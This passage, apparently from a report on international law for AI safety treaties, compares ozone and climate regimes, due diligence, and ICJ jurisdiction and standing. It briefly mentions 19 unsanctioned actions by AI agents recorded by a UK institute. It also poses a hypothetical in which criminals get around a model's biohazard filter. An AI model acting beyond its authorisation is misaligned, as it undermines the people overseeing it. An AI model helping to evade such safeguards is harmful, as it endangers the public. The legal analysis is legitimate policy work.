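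The parties opened the talks in December 2005, a few weeks before the deadline, and took seven years to finish them. Japan and Russia refused to accept a second round of limits while the United States and China had none under the Protocol, and Canada withdrew from Kyoto. In Doha in December 2012, the remaining countries agreed on limits for 2013 to 2020.

The Doha Amendment needed acceptance by 144 states, three-quarters of Kyoto's parties. It reached that number in October 2020 and entered into force on 31 December, the last day of the period it covered. The countries with targets had mostly been applying them voluntarily, as the superpowers did with SALT II, so the limits had some effect despite the delay. But a state that ignored its target before the amendment entered into force would not have breached a treaty duty then in force.

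Article 3(9) therefore worked where its wording was precise, since the parties started talks by the date it set. But it set no deadline for finishing them and provided no way to avoid slow ratification, and both gaps caused delays. Similar changes made through the Copenhagen ozone adjustments took ten months.

All the countries that stayed in the Kyoto Protocol met their emission limits for the first period, some by buying credits for cuts made elsewhere. Russia and its neighbours needed few new cuts, since their industries had collapsed after 1990. Worldwide carbon dioxide emissions from fossil fuels were more than 50 percent higher in 2012 than in 1990, mostly because of growth in countries that had no limits.

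### Pledges every five years

The Paris Agreement of 2015 replaced negotiated national limits with targets that each party chooses for itself, though the ICJ held in 2025 that this choice is not entirely free. Every five years, each party must submit a new target, which should go further than its last. The parties review their collective progress two years before each round. Further steps no longer depend on a new mandate or on enough states ratifying an amendment.

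The third round of targets was due by 10 February 2025, but only 13 of the 195 parties met the deadline. They included the United States, because the Biden administration had submitted its target before leaving office. UN officials encouraged the others to submit by September, and more than 110 parties had submitted targets by the time the annual climate conference opened in Belém, Brazil, that November. The deadline therefore had little force, although most parties submitted a target within the year.

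The content of the pledges matters more. UNEP estimated in November 2025 that the world would warm by 2.3 to 2.5°C this century if states fully carried out their pledges, and by 2.8°C under existing policies. The Paris Agreement aims to keep warming well below 2°C and to pursue efforts to limit it to 1.5°C. When states adopted the Agreement, projected warming was around 3 to 3.5°C. Some of the improvement since then is due to cheaper solar panels and batteries, and it is hard to say how much is due to the pledges.

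The United States has left the Paris Agreement twice and is now outside it. The first withdrawal lasted from November 2020 to February 2021. President Trump gave notice of the second in January 2025, and it took effect on 27 January 2026. That month he also ordered a withdrawal from the Framework Convention. A state can leave the Convention a year after giving formal notice, so the United States was still a party to it in late 2026.

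### Why the same method gave different results

The promises of further talks do not explain the difference between the ozone and climate treaties, because climate negotiators kept to their schedule about as well as ozone negotiators did. Governments finished the Montreal Protocol in the year the 1985 resolution suggested and the Kyoto Protocol in the year the Berlin Mandate set, and they opened the Doha talks before their deadline.

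A fairly small number of chemical companies made CFCs, and the American firm DuPont made about a quarter of the world's supply. Governments could regulate a few factories and measure how much they produced. Greenhouse gases come from power stations, vehicles, farms and forests in every country.

In 1987, many uses of CFCs had no obvious replacement, though substitutes are often given as the main reason for the ozone treaty's success. Companies invested in replacements partly because the treaty would create a market for them. DuPont announced in 1988 that it would stop making CFCs, and it expected to sell the alternatives. A limit can therefore help create the substitutes that make it tolerable, as long as companies think it will last. Clean energy has followed a similar path, but more slowly and with heavy subsidies.

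Cost probably mattered most. American officials estimated in the 1980s that the Montreal Protocol's benefits to the United States, mainly fewer deaths from skin cancer, would be many times its cost. A government that expects such a gain needs little pressure. Fossil fuels supplied most of the world's energy when the climate talks began, and still do. Countries that cut emissions pay soon, while the benefits are shared with all other countries and spread over many decades.

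The ozone and climate treaties also had different decision rules. The climate parties need consensus for substantive decisions because they have never agreed on a voting rule, mainly because of opposition from oil exporters. Weighted majorities would have made it easier to adopt texts, but I doubt they would have made much difference to emissions, because a major economy would have left, or never joined, before letting others set its energy policy. States accepted majority rule on ozone because the stakes were lower, so the rule was partly a result of the favourable conditions.

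Hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), which replaced CFCs in refrigerators and air conditioners, allow a better comparison. They barely affect ozone but warm the climate. Kyoto's limits included them, but their use was still growing by 10 to 15 percent a year in 2016. That October, after seven years of negotiation, the ozone treaty's parties adopted an amendment in Kigali to cut HFCs by 80 to 85 percent over the following decades. According to the Ozone Secretariat's *Kigali Amendment* (2026), 175 of the Protocol's 198 parties have ratified the amendment, and world production and consumption of HFCs peaked in 2023 and fell in 2024.

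The Secretariat argues that limits on production and consumption suited HFCs better than the climate treaties' limits on emissions. It has an interest in saying so, and one year of decline is not much evidence. But the comparison is useful because the environmental danger was the same under both regimes. It also shows how much the right conditions matter, since HFCs, like CFCs, were made by few producers and could be replaced in many uses.

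### Which conditions AI shares

Frontier AI is most like CFCs in having few producers. The United States and China could regulate most of them, and the developers depend on advanced chips that very few manufacturers can make. The similarity may not last, because training a model of a given ability becomes cheaper every year, and a finished model is much easier to copy than a chemical plant. Scientists can also measure CFCs in the air without a government's permission, which they cannot do with training runs.

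AI looks much more like fossil fuels than CFCs, both in the substitutes available and in what states would lose by accepting limits. Smaller or specialised systems could replace general-purpose models for some uses, but a state that accepted a limit would still give up some of the advantage it expects from leading in AI. DuPont could hope to profit from the CFC phase-out, but an AI company would be in a similar position only if safer models were nearly as capable and a treaty created demand for them, for instance by requiring safety tests that its rivals could not yet pass.

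The adjustment procedure is attractive for AI because any compute threshold written into a treaty would soon be out of date, and a replacement that needed years of ratification would be obsolete before it took effect. The decision rule is still an open question. The United States and China would be unlikely to let a majority of other countries set their limits. They might accept a rule like the Montreal Protocol's original one, with votes weighted by each country's share of the world's computing power, especially if it applied first to technical questions such as which training runs a government must report.

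## Duties to make best efforts to reduce a risk

A state can keep every promise to negotiate and still do nothing to reduce the danger, so treaties often also require states to act, for example to "ensure" that companies behave safely or to take "all appropriate measures" against some harm. Most of these promises are obligations of conduct, which courts judge by due diligence, meaning the care that a responsible government would take in the circumstances. Courts would probably judge a promise of best efforts on AI the same way.

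### What a sponsor owes for its mining company

The fullest account of due diligence over private companies concerns deep-sea mining. A company may explore the seabed beyond national waters only if a state sponsors it, and the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea gives the sponsor a "responsibility to ensure" that the company follows the rules. Nauru, a Pacific island state with about 10,000 people, had sponsored such a company and worried that it could not afford to pay damages if something went wrong. The International Seabed Authority, which regulates the mining, asked the Seabed Disputes Chamber of ITLOS what sponsors owe.

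According to ITLOS's *Responsibilities and Obligations of States with Respect to Activities in the Area* (2011), a state does not have to guarantee that a company it sponsors will obey the rules. It has "to deploy adequate means, to exercise best possible efforts, to do the utmost". The state is responsible only for its own failure to control the company, so it has done nothing wrong if the company breaks the rules despite careful supervision.

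A best-efforts duty suits AI because private firms train most frontier models. If a treaty required each party to ensure that its developers tested their models before release, a government would not be liable every time a firm cheated, but it would be liable if it made no rule, appointed no inspectors or ignored the results.

### What the state knew and what it could do

*Due Diligence in International Law* (Besson, 2023) lists the factors that make the due diligence standard stricter or looser, including knowledge of the danger, control over its source, capacity to act, and how likely and severe the harm is.

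The leading case on how much a state must know before it has to act is *Application of the Convention on the Prevention and Punishment of the Crime of Genocide* (2007). In July 1995 Bosnian Serb forces killed more than 7,000 Muslim men and boys at Srebrenica, and Bosnia blamed Serbia, which had armed and paid those forces. The ICJ held that Serbia had neither committed the genocide nor been complicit in it, but had breached its duty to prevent it. The duty to act began when Serbia learned, or should normally have learned, of a serious risk of genocide, even if it was not certain that genocide would happen. Serbia's leaders could hardly have missed the risk once Bosnian Serb forces had decided to take the town.

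Because of the words "should have learned", a government cannot protect itself by not asking about a risk. In *Obligations of States in respect of Climate Change* (2025), the ICJ added that states must actively seek the scientific information they need to judge a risk. Governments would often have to seek out such information about AI. Kierans, Rittichier and Sonsayar (2025) argue in *Catastrophic Liability* that many laboratories reveal too little about their safety measures and testing for outsiders to verify their claims.

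A state that knows of a risk must use all the means reasonably available to it. The Court expected more of Serbia because its political, military and financial links with the Bosnian Serb forces gave it more influence over them than any other state had. The Court also held that a state cannot escape responsibility by proving that its efforts would have failed anyway, because several states acting together might have succeeded. By the same reasoning, a government that let its developers skip safety tests could not defend itself by saying that a rival would have built the same model.

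Courts disagree somewhat about how much to expect from poorer states. The Seabed Disputes Chamber applied the general duties of sponsors equally to rich and poor states because it feared that companies would otherwise look for "sponsoring States 'of convenience'" with weak rules. In its climate opinion, the ICJ gave much more weight to each state's resources. The Chamber's approach seems better for AI, at least for states that choose to host frontier developers, because a laboratory could move its headquarters to a state with weaker rules, while a country has less control over its exposure to the climate.

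### How grave the risk was and how closely the state watched

Due diligence becomes stricter as the risk grows. The ITLOS chamber expected more care in exploring for minerals than in prospecting for them, and the most care in extracting them. Risk depends on both the probability and the severity of harm, so a small chance of a disaster can require as much care as a large chance of ordinary damage. States must take "plausible indications of potential risks" into account even when the science is uncertain. The 19 unsanctioned actions by AI agents that the UK AI Security Institute recorded would probably count as plausible indications of a risk of loss of control, though they provide little evidence of how likely a catastrophe is.

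The standard also rises over time. The seabed authority's rules for one kind of mineral required companies to use the best environmental practices, and the Chamber read that requirement into the authority's older rules for another mineral, which had not included it. An AI treaty that required only "appropriate testing" could therefore demand much more in 2030 than in 2027 without an amendment.

Besides passing a law, a state must enforce it, which includes monitoring private firms, and keep it up to date. The Chamber held that a sponsoring state could not replace legislation with a private contract with the company. Other states could not rely on such a contract and might never see it. The ruling rested partly on the wording of the law of the sea convention, which calls for "laws and regulations", so it does not automatically apply elsewhere. But the concern about secrecy applies equally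 to voluntary agreements between governments and AI developers, because another state would find it hard to tell whether such an agreement required anything.

### Assessing, warning and cooperating

If an activity may cause significant environmental harm abroad, the state where it takes place must assess the risk first. Where necessary, that state must also notify and consult the states that could be harmed. These steps are part of due diligence, but a court can rule separately that a state has breached them, as one did against Uruguay in the pulp mills case.

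A treaty may also create a body that gives advice. In *Whaling in the Antarctic* (2014), the ICJ considered how far states must take such advice into account. The whaling convention lets governments permit killing whales for scientific research. Australia argued that Japan's Antarctic research programme was really commercial whaling. The International Whaling Commission, the convention's governing body, had recommended that members consider whether they could do their research without killing whales. Its recommendations were not binding, and Japan had not supported several of them.

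The Court held that the parties nevertheless had a duty to cooperate with the Commission and its Scientific Committee, and so had to give "due regard" to those recommendations. It found no evidence that Japan had studied whether non-lethal methods were feasible, either when it set its catch targets or later. This lack of evidence counted heavily in the Court's conclusion, by twelve votes to four, that Japan's permits were not for the purposes of scientific research. The Court ordered Japan to revoke them.

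Japan could have rejected the advice after studying it. A duty to cooperate with an AI treaty's scientific committee would likewise leave the final decision with governments, but each would need a record showing that it had considered the committee's recommendations. Such a duty binds a state only while it remains a member, and Japan left the whaling convention in 2019.

### The climate opinions of 2024 and 2025

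Two advisory opinions on climate change explain how demanding due diligence becomes when the danger is very large. In May 2024 the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea (ITLOS) advised a group of small island states that greenhouse gas emissions pollute the sea, so parties to the law of the sea convention must take all necessary measures against these emissions. It called the due diligence standard "stringent" because the risk of serious and irreversible harm is high. It also held that a state does not satisfy this duty simply by complying with the Paris Agreement.

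The UN General Assembly had asked the ICJ a wider question in March 2023, after a campaign that Pacific law students started and Vanuatu's government led. It wanted to know what international law requires states to do to protect the climate, and what the legal consequences are if they fail. The United States and other large emitters argued that the climate treaties were the only relevant law and that those treaties left states largely free to decide how much to cut their emissions. In July 2025 all fourteen judges rejected both arguments.

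In paragraph 175, the International Court of Justice observed that the line between obligations of conduct and obligations of result is "not necessarily an impermeable one", and that neither kind is automatically more demanding. The Court held that a government cannot meet a duty to adopt national climate policies by adopting them "as a mere formality". The policies must be able to achieve the goal. The duty looks like an obligation of result, because a government either has policies or does not, but deciding whether those policies can achieve the goal requires the kind of judgment that courts make about effort.

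Conversely, a duty to act carefully can include a duty to produce a specific result, such as a completed impact assessment, as *'Handle with Care'* (Coco and Dias, 2024), a study of due diligence and AI, points out. A tribunal can check whether the assessment exists without deciding how careful the government was in general.

The ICJ's reasoning could give some force to the Council of Europe's AI convention, whose explanatory report accepts existing laws as a way to meet an obligation of result. A complaining state could now argue that existing laws do not produce the required result if they cannot achieve the convention's aims, though it would still have to overcome the convention's loose wording.

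The Court agreed with ITLOS that the standard for climate change is stringent. It relied on the urgency of the danger, which affects every state, and on science that had "indisputably established" the risk. In *The 2025 International Court of Justice Advisory Opinion on Obligations of States*, Foster (2025) calls the duty to regulate private actors the opinion's "golden thread". A government whose companies emit too much is responsible for its own failure to regulate them, so nobody has to prove that the companies acted on its behalf.

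"Stringent" is still vague. A government can expect a court to look closely at its excuses, but the Court gave no scale for judging which measures are enough. A stringent standard may also be harder to justify for AI. The possible harm is at least as grave, but the Court relied on a scientific consensus, and there is no such consensus about the most serious AI risks.

### National pledges as legal duties

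Under the Paris Agreement each party chooses its own emissions target. Several governments told the Court that the content of a target was therefore up to them. The International Court of Justice instead found three sets of duties:

- Each party must prepare, communicate and maintain a target, account for it, and submit a new one every five years. These are obligations of result, so a party that submits nothing is in breach however good its climate policies are.
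- Each new target must be more demanding than the last and reflect the party's "highest possible ambition". The party must do its utmost to meet this standard, and the target must be able to make an adequate contribution to limiting warming to 1.5°C. What counts as adequate depends on the party's resources and its past emissions, among other things.
- Each party must then make best efforts to reach its target, with measures that are reasonably capable of achieving it. It does not have to guarantee success.

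The second set of duties comes from the parties' statement that each target "will" represent a progression. Some governments argued that this was only an encouragement, but the Court read "will" as prescriptive. Drafters who want to leave a matter to each government's discretion should therefore say so, especially in a treaty that is otherwise binding.

The Court also held that 1.5°C had become the primary goal of the Paris Agreement, which mentions both 1.5°C and 2°C. It relied on decisions that the parties' conference adopted in 2021 and 2023, which it treated as later agreements on what the treaty means. This is a generous reading, because in 2021 the parties mainly resolved "to pursue efforts", much as the treaty already said. Still, the ruling shows that conference decisions can tighten a treaty without an amendment. Governments that join an AI treaty may therefore become more careful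 about what they let its conference adopt.

In Foster's view, the Court's most important contribution on this subject is its ruling that parties do not have complete discretion over their targets. The ruling's weakness is that it only requires the targets to be capable of limiting warming to 1.5°C "when taken together". The Court did not divide the remaining emissions between countries, so a government cannot calculate its own share from the opinion. The Court's reading of Article VI of the NPT has a similar weakness, because it also requires each state to help produce a result that no single state controls. A tribunal could still identify clear failures, such as a target weaker than the one before it.

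According to Foster, Judges Bhandari and Cleveland thought the Court's opinion should have put more emphasis on fossil fuel production, because irreversible harm is inevitable if governments keep licensing and subsidising it at the present pace. The Court did say that a state could act wrongfully by granting exploration licences or subsidies, but it did not say when this would be wrongful. Foster also notes that 2024 was the first year in which the world was more than 1.5°C warmer than before industrialisation. This shows that little room is left to meet the long-term goal, though one such year does not mean that the goal has failed.

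### Cooperation as a legal duty

The International Court of Justice has never recognised a general duty to negotiate, but its climate opinion comes close to recognising one for the environment. In paragraphs 140 to 142, the court held that customary law requires states to cooperate to protect the environment. It cited the UN Charter, a 1970 General Assembly declaration, and many environmental treaties and declarations. It also reasoned that governments acting separately may achieve nothing meaningful.

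Paragraphs 301 to 308 set out the duty. States do not have to conclude treaties, but they must make "good faith efforts to arrive at appropriate forms" of collective action, and must keep cooperating afterwards. They have some choice over how they cooperate, but their effort is not "an entirely voluntary contribution" that nobody else may examine. Courts can also use the duty to judge whether existing treaties are still adequate or whether states must agree on something further.

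The duty binds states that have left the climate treaties or never joined them. Foster points out that the United States is therefore still bound by customary law after leaving the Paris Agreement. A state outside the treaties may meet the duty by cooperating as fully as a member would. If it does not cooperate that fully, it has the "full burden" of showing that its policies comply with customary law.

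The Court was less clear about what more custom requires of parties that fully comply with the climate treaties. It said that full compliance "suggests" substantial compliance with custom, but also that compliance with the treaties alone does not fulfil the customary duties. States that want an AI treaty to define all their duties on the subject would have to say so expressly, since the Court found that the climate treaties had not displaced the customary rules.

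### When the breach comes too late

In Bosnia v. Serbia, the ICJ held that Serbia's duty to act began when it should have known of the risk of genocide, but that a state breaches the duty to prevent genocide only if genocide takes place. The Court took the second point from the International Law Commission's articles on state responsibility, under which a state breaches a duty to prevent an event when the event occurs.

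For AI, this rule could make a duty of prevention almost useless. A government could ignore every warning for years, and other states could not establish a breach until a catastrophe happened. Remedies would also be uncertain by then. Tran (2026) argues in *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* that research on responsible AI has neglected compensation and the question of who is liable, especially for harm that crosses borders.

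The rule may not apply to every duty of care. The ITLOS chamber noted that under customary law a sponsor can be responsible for failing to meet its obligations even if no material damage results. The ICJ wrote in 2025 that a state commits a wrongful act if it does not exercise due diligence to prevent significant environmental harm, and that the duty applies before any harm has occurred. That passage seems to make carelessness itself the breach. But the General Assembly had asked about states that had already caused significant harm, so the Court did not have to decide whether a careless state commits a wrongful act if no harm follows.

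Coco and Dias take the narrower view that a state breaches its general duty to protect other states from harm only once the harm occurs, and in some cases only if it then fails to pay compensation. The compensation condition goes too far, because it would let a rich state be careless as long as it paid for the damage. But a government that wanted to avoid responsibility could cite their main conclusion, so a treaty should specify whether a state can breach the duty before harm occurs, rather than leave that to a court.

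The solution is to make a state's failure to adopt a safeguard a breach in itself. If a treaty says that each party "shall prevent" the release of models that can help people make biological weapons, a state without any safety law might not be in breach until a company released such a model. The treaty could instead require each party to have a law in force by a certain date that bans release before an independent test. A state without the law would then be in breach the day after that date, and anyone could check whether the law existed.

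If a treaty lists only precise safeguards, a government can comply with an outdated list while a new danger grows. The law of the sea addresses this problem by combining specific duties, such as carrying out impact assessments, with a general duty of due diligence. An AI treaty could do the same, so that breaches of the specific duties could be identified early and the general duty would cover dangers the drafters did not foresee.

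### Does custom already bind states on AI?

If customary law already required states to take care over AI, even states that refused to join a treaty would have duties. The argument that customary law requires this starts with two cases. In 1941 an arbitral tribunal held Canada responsible for smelter fumes that damaged farms and forests in Washington State. In 1949, after British warships struck mines in Albanian waters, the ICJ held in *Corfu Channel* that a state must not knowingly allow others to use its territory for acts contrary to the rights of other states.

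Coco and Dias argue that neither rule is limited to a particular technology or to the environment. They note that the duty not to cause harm abroad has roots in disputes over weapons, the treatment of foreigners and hostile propaganda. In 1983 the International Law Commission's rapporteur denied intending to confine the subject to ecology. Some governments also read the duty broadly. Costa Rica, for instance, considers that it covers non-physical harm caused through digital technology.

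*Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (Druzin, Boute and Ramsden, 2025) argues that international law already requires states to regulate AI to reduce the risk of human extinction. It bases this on the duty to protect life under human rights law and on the precautionary principle, which it treats as a general principle of international law. Under that principle, scientific uncertainty is not a reason to postpone action against serious or irreversible damage. Human rights treaties mainly protect people within a state's own jurisdiction, but this limit matters less for extinction, which would kill a state's own population too.

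Considerable legal authority weighs against extending the environmental rules. The International Law Commission's articles on preventing cross-border harm cover only physical uses of territory with physical effects abroad. Druzin and colleagues themselves cite a 2006 World Trade Organization panel, which found that no international court had authoritatively recognised precaution as a general or customary principle. They also cite a scholar who thinks precaution is confined to the environment. In 2025 the ICJ used precaution to help define due diligence, and described the duty to cooperate as one "for the protection of the environment". Governments also disagree on the closely related question of whether states have a binding duty of due diligence over cyber operations. Costa Rica, Finland and France, among others, accept such a duty, while Britain and Israel have said that customary law does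 not yet contain one.

An engineered disease or an attack on a power grid would meet the requirement of physical effects, so the requirement would exclude less than it might seem. The chain of events is a harder problem, because a model trained in one country might cause harm only after a stranger in a second country downloads it and uses it to attack a third. Chesterman (2021) warns in *Weapons of Mass Disruption* that harmful AI systems will not stay within one jurisdiction.

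*Corfu Channel* probably applies if a government knows that a group on its territory is using AI to attack another country's hospitals and does nothing. Custom is much less likely to require governments to license training runs or test models before release. Few states do either, and fewer still do so because they believe international law requires it. Druzin and colleagues make a good case for what the law should be, but a state that wants firm duties of this kind will need a treaty.

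### A benchmark without a temperature limit

On climate change, the parties had accepted the goal of limiting warming to 1.5°C, so the ICJ could say that national targets must be capable of achieving it. No treaty contains a comparable limit for AI, so a sceptic could object that a court would have nothing to measure "best efforts" against.

The objection is partly mistaken. Serbia had no target for how hard to try at Srebrenica, and the duties of states that sponsor seabed mining do not depend on a permitted amount of damage. A common target is most useful when many countries contribute to one total and must divide the reductions among themselves. A single badly tested AI model could do great harm, so a tribunal could judge the care of the state that hosted its developer without knowing what other states had done. The objection is stronger for risks that build up through competition, where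 each state's faster development puts pressure on the others. It also matters in practice, because judges without an agreed standard tend to defer to governments on technical matters.

International scientific assessments could fill part of the gap. The *International AI Safety Report*, which the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio chairs, published its first full edition in January 2025, with advisers from 30 countries. In August 2025 the UN General Assembly created a 40-member scientific panel on AI. Such reports would help most with proving knowledge, because a government could hardly claim that it had no reason to know of a danger once a widely accepted assessment had described it. Reports could also record which tests careful developers already perform, and the ICJ accepts that even non-binding standards can help show what due diligence requires.

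Governments would still have to decide how much risk is acceptable after reading the reports. In the climate treaties, scientists described the effects of different levels of warming, and governments then chose the goal. The General Assembly likewise asked its AI panel for findings that inform policy without prescribing it. AI science is also less settled than climate science. Druzin and colleagues accept that scientists have reached no consensus on the probability of an AI catastrophe, and a yearly report can be out of date within months. The panel may also lack authority with the United States, the country that matters most, which voted against appointing the panel's members.

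A treaty conference could turn scientific findings into a benchmark by adopting specific tests on the panel's advice. It might decide, for example, that no company may release a model that helps untrained people complete certain steps in making a pathogen. The conference could update the test regularly, as the ozone treaty's parties adjust their limits. This would give a tribunal a firmer standard than the general aim of safety, though governments would first have to agree on the test.

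### A state that hosts a frontier developer

Suppose an AI treaty required each party to take all appropriate measures to prevent models developed on its territory from causing catastrophic harm abroad. A company in Ruritania, the invented state with the larger AI industry, finds in its own tests that its newest model gives substantial help with designing dangerous viruses. The company publishes the result in a long technical report, adds a filter that blocks requests for such help, and releases the model. Criminals get around the filter and cause an outbreak in Arcadia.

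Ruritania's health ministry says nobody there had read the report. That defence should fail, because the danger was public and a government with a large AI industry should have people who read such reports. If the company had hidden the result, Ruritania would have a better defence, but only if it had required developers to disclose their findings and had checked whether they did.

Ruritania also argues that the chance of an outbreak was small and that an Arcadian company was about to release a similar model, but neither point helps it much. Even a small chance is serious when so many people could die, and a state cannot excuse its own inaction by showing that the harm might have happened anyway. As a rich country with its own experts, Ruritania could have delayed the release or paid for independent tests.

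Ruritania's only safety measure was a voluntary agreement in which the company promised to test its models "responsibly". A tribunal would probably find this inadequate, because the agreement was unpublished, it gave the government no power to stop a release, and officials never checked whether the company was keeping it. The company's own tests were a form of risk assessment, but Ruritania did not review them. It also did not warn Arcadia, which could have used a warning to prepare its hospitals and tighten its checks on orders for synthetic DNA.

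The treaty's scientific committee had recommended independent testing before release. Ruritania was free to reject that advice, for instance because sharing the model with outside testers might let someone steal it. But its files contain no sign that anyone considered the recommendation, and as in the whaling case, that would count against it.

Ruritania would therefore probably be in breach. The result would be different if it had required a licence, employed competent inspectors and commissioned independent tests, and the company had deceived them all. Arcadia would have suffered the same outbreak, but Ruritania would have exercised due diligence, so Arcadia would have no claim for breach unless the treaty made states pay for such accidents regardless of fault.

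If the criminals had failed, Ruritania could argue that it had not yet breached the general duty, for the reason the ICJ gave in Bosnia v. Serbia. Arcadia would have a much safer claim if the treaty had also required states to pass a licensing law by a fixed date.

The case becomes harder if the company has its headquarters in Ruritania, trains the model in a rented data centre in a second country and sells access from a third. Each government could say that one of the others was better placed to act. Under due diligence, each state answers for its own failure to use the means it had, so a tribunal need not pick only one of them. The country with the data centre might have been able to detect the training run but not to read the test results, while Ruritania could have demanded the results from the company's managers. A treaty could prevent much of this argument by assigning specific tasks.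 For example, the state where the developer has its headquarters could handle licensing, and the state where the computers are could report large training runs.

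## Who could enforce these duties, and with what effect

Arcadia could have a strong claim against Ruritania over the outbreak but no court able to hear it. Even if Ruritania had consented to a court's jurisdiction, Arcadia would need the right to bring this particular claim and a remedy that was still useful when the judgment came. Without a court, Arcadia would have to put pressure on Ruritania in other ways.

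### Which AI states have accepted the ICJ's jurisdiction

In July 2024, 74 states had standing declarations accepting the ICJ's general jurisdiction, by the count in the United Nations' *Declarations Recognizing as Compulsory the Jurisdiction of the International Court of Justice*. Iceland added one in February 2026, according to the Treaty Database's *Statute of the International Court of Justice*, a Dutch government record. The positions of the main AI states vary:

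| State | Position on general jurisdiction |
|---|---|
| United States | Ended its acceptance in 1986 |
| China | None; in 1972 Beijing refused to recognise the declaration of the previous Chinese government |
| France | Ended its acceptance in 1974 |
| South Korea, Singapore, United Arab Emirates | None |
| Britain | Accepts, but not for disputes with Commonwealth countries or about nuclear weapons |
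| India | Accepts, but not for disputes over national security measures, or under a multilateral treaty unless all its parties join the case |
| Germany | Accepts, but not for disputes over military deployments abroad or military use of its territory |
| Canada | Accepts, but not for disputes with Commonwealth countries |
| Japan | Accepts, with no exception for security or technology |

The United States and France both withdrew from the International Court of Justice's compulsory jurisdiction after other states had sued them, the United States over its support for rebels in Nicaragua and France over its nuclear tests. Most states that accept the court's jurisdiction do so only on condition of reciprocity, which lets a state that is sued rely on the exceptions in the suing state's own acceptance. If India sued Japan over an AI treaty, Japan could invoke India's exception for national security.

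An AI treaty would therefore need its own jurisdiction clause. The Genocide Convention has one in Article IX, which allowed The Gambia to sue Myanmar even though Myanmar has made no general declaration. But when the United States and China joined, both rejected Article IX by making reservations, which are statements that exclude part of a treaty for the state making them. An AI treaty could prohibit reservations to its jurisdiction clause, though one or both countries might then refuse to join.

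An AI safety treaty should keep the conditions for filing a case simple. In 2011 the ICJ dismissed Georgia's case against Russia under the treaty on racial discrimination because that treaty's jurisdiction clause required an attempt at negotiation first, and Georgia had not tried to negotiate on that subject.

### The Marshall Islands sue the nuclear powers

The United States tested 67 nuclear weapons in the Marshall Islands between 1946 and 1958. In April 2014 the islands' government filed applications at the International Court of Justice against all nine nuclear-armed states for failing to negotiate disarmament. Only the cases against Britain, India and Pakistan went ahead, because those three had accepted the Court's compulsory jurisdiction and the other six did not consent. The claim against Britain relied on Article VI of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, while the claims against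 India and Pakistan relied on customary law because neither had joined the treaty. According to the ILA Reporter's *Nuclear Disarmament Reappears at the International Court of Justice* (2017), the Marshall Islands wanted the Court to declare a breach and order each state to comply within a year.

The Court never considered those requests. In *Marshall Islands v. United Kingdom* (2016), the ICJ upheld Britain's objection that the two states had no legal dispute when the case began. The judges split eight to eight, and President Ronny Abraham's casting vote broke the tie. Fietta's *ICJ declines jurisdiction in Marshall Islands nuclear weapons cases* reports votes of nine to seven in the cases against India and Pakistan.

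The majority held that a dispute exists only if the accused state knew, or could not have failed to know, that the other state opposed its position. The Marshall Islands' best evidence was a speech at a conference in Mexico two months before it filed the case, in which its representative said that states with nuclear arsenals were failing to fulfil their legal obligations. Britain had not attended the conference. The Court also found the speech too general because it did not identify what Britain had done wrong.

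Several dissenters objected that earlier cases had not required such awareness. Judge James Crawford pointed out that the Court had often let later events cure a defect of this kind, and by the time of the hearings Britain plainly disagreed with the claim. The vote totals differed because Vice-President Abdulqawi Yusuf saw a dispute with Britain, which had voted against UN resolutions calling for disarmament negotiations, but not with India and Pakistan, which had supported them.

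The dissenters have the better argument. The majority's rule reasonably gives a government a chance to answer before it has to defend itself in court, but Britain had answered at length over two years of pleadings. Alberto Alvarez-Jimenez goes further, writing in *The International Law Gaze* that the Court "bowed to nuclear weapons States". That seems harsh on the legal reasoning, since the Marshall Islands could in principle have written Britain a letter and sued again.

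Britain soon closed that route by replacing its declaration, with immediate effect, in February 2017. The minister's statement to Parliament, *International Court of Justice* (Duncan, 2017), linked the change to the Marshall Islands case. A state must now give Britain six months' written notice before suing, and may not bring a claim that is substantially the same as an earlier one. Britain also excluded disputes connected with nuclear weapons, unless the other four nuclear-weapon states under the NPT have consented and are taking part. BASIC's *UK revokes ICJ jurisdiction over its nuclear weapons* notes that the exclusion would cover even a British nuclear attack on a country without such weapons.

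Britain can still change its declaration at any time, so six months' notice gives it time to exclude the dispute described in the notice. Canada adopted the same combination in 2023. This is another reason to put jurisdiction in the treaty itself, where no party can change it alone.

Before suing, a state with a complaint about AI should send the other state a letter that names the duty and the conduct that allegedly breached it. The Gambia sent Myanmar such a letter in October 2019 and sued a month later. Myanmar had not replied, and in 2022 the ICJ treated its silence as part of the evidence that a dispute existed.

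### Who may complain

Many breaches of an AI treaty would harm no particular country, at least at first. If a government skips a required safety test and nothing goes wrong, no other country has a loss to claim for. International law deals with this through obligations owed to all parties (*erga omnes partes*), which any party to the treaty may invoke.

The ICJ decided a case on this basis in 2012. Hissène Habré, the former ruler of Chad, had lived in Senegal since losing power in 1990, and Senegal had neither tried him for torture nor extradited him. Belgium sued under the UN Convention against Torture. The Court held that every party had an interest in the others' compliance, so Belgium did not have to show a special interest. The Court ordered Senegal to send the case for prosecution without further delay if it did not extradite Habré. A special court in Dakar convicted him in 2016.

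The Gambia relied on that ruling when it sued Myanmar over attacks on the Rohingya, a Muslim minority. More than 700,000 Rohingya had fled to Bangladesh. In *The Gambia v. Myanmar* (2026), the ICJ found that Myanmar had committed genocide. Bajpai's *Standing Is Not Representation* (2026) gives the vote as nine to six. According to EJIL: Talk!'s *Reparation for the Rohingya* (2026), this was the first time the Court had ordered reparation at the request of a state that was not itself injured. Myanmar had argued that almost no state practice supported such a claim.

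An AI treaty would probably create similar rights if it presented catastrophic risk as a common concern of its parties. A duty between two particular states, such as a promise to share test results with each other, might not qualify. A clause allowing any party to complain about any breach would be the simplest solution.

Under a rule from 1954, the ICJ also will not decide a case if it would first have to rule on the legal position of a state that is not a party to the case. Portugal lost a case against Australia for this reason in 1995. Australia had made a treaty with Indonesia about the seabed off East Timor, and the Court could not judge that treaty without deciding whether Indonesia was entitled to make it.

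Negotiations nearly always involve other states' conduct. Judge Peter Tomka thought Britain and the Marshall Islands had a dispute, but still voted to end the case because he believed the Court could not assess one nuclear power's efforts without the others taking part in the case. If that view prevailed, no state could sue over failed AI talks unless every important participant had accepted the court's jurisdiction.

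Tomka's view probably goes too far. In 1992 the ICJ let Nauru sue Australia alone over damage from phosphate mining, although Australia had administered the island jointly with Britain and New Zealand. A court could likewise decide, without judging any other state, that Ruritania missed its meetings. That would be much harder if Ruritania argued in its defence that a third country had made the talks pointless.

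### Declarations, orders and an unfinished dam

Courts rarely award money for a failure to negotiate, because nobody can say what agreement good-faith talks would have produced. They usually declare a breach, as the ICJ did against Uruguay in the Pulp Mills case, or order the parties to negotiate.

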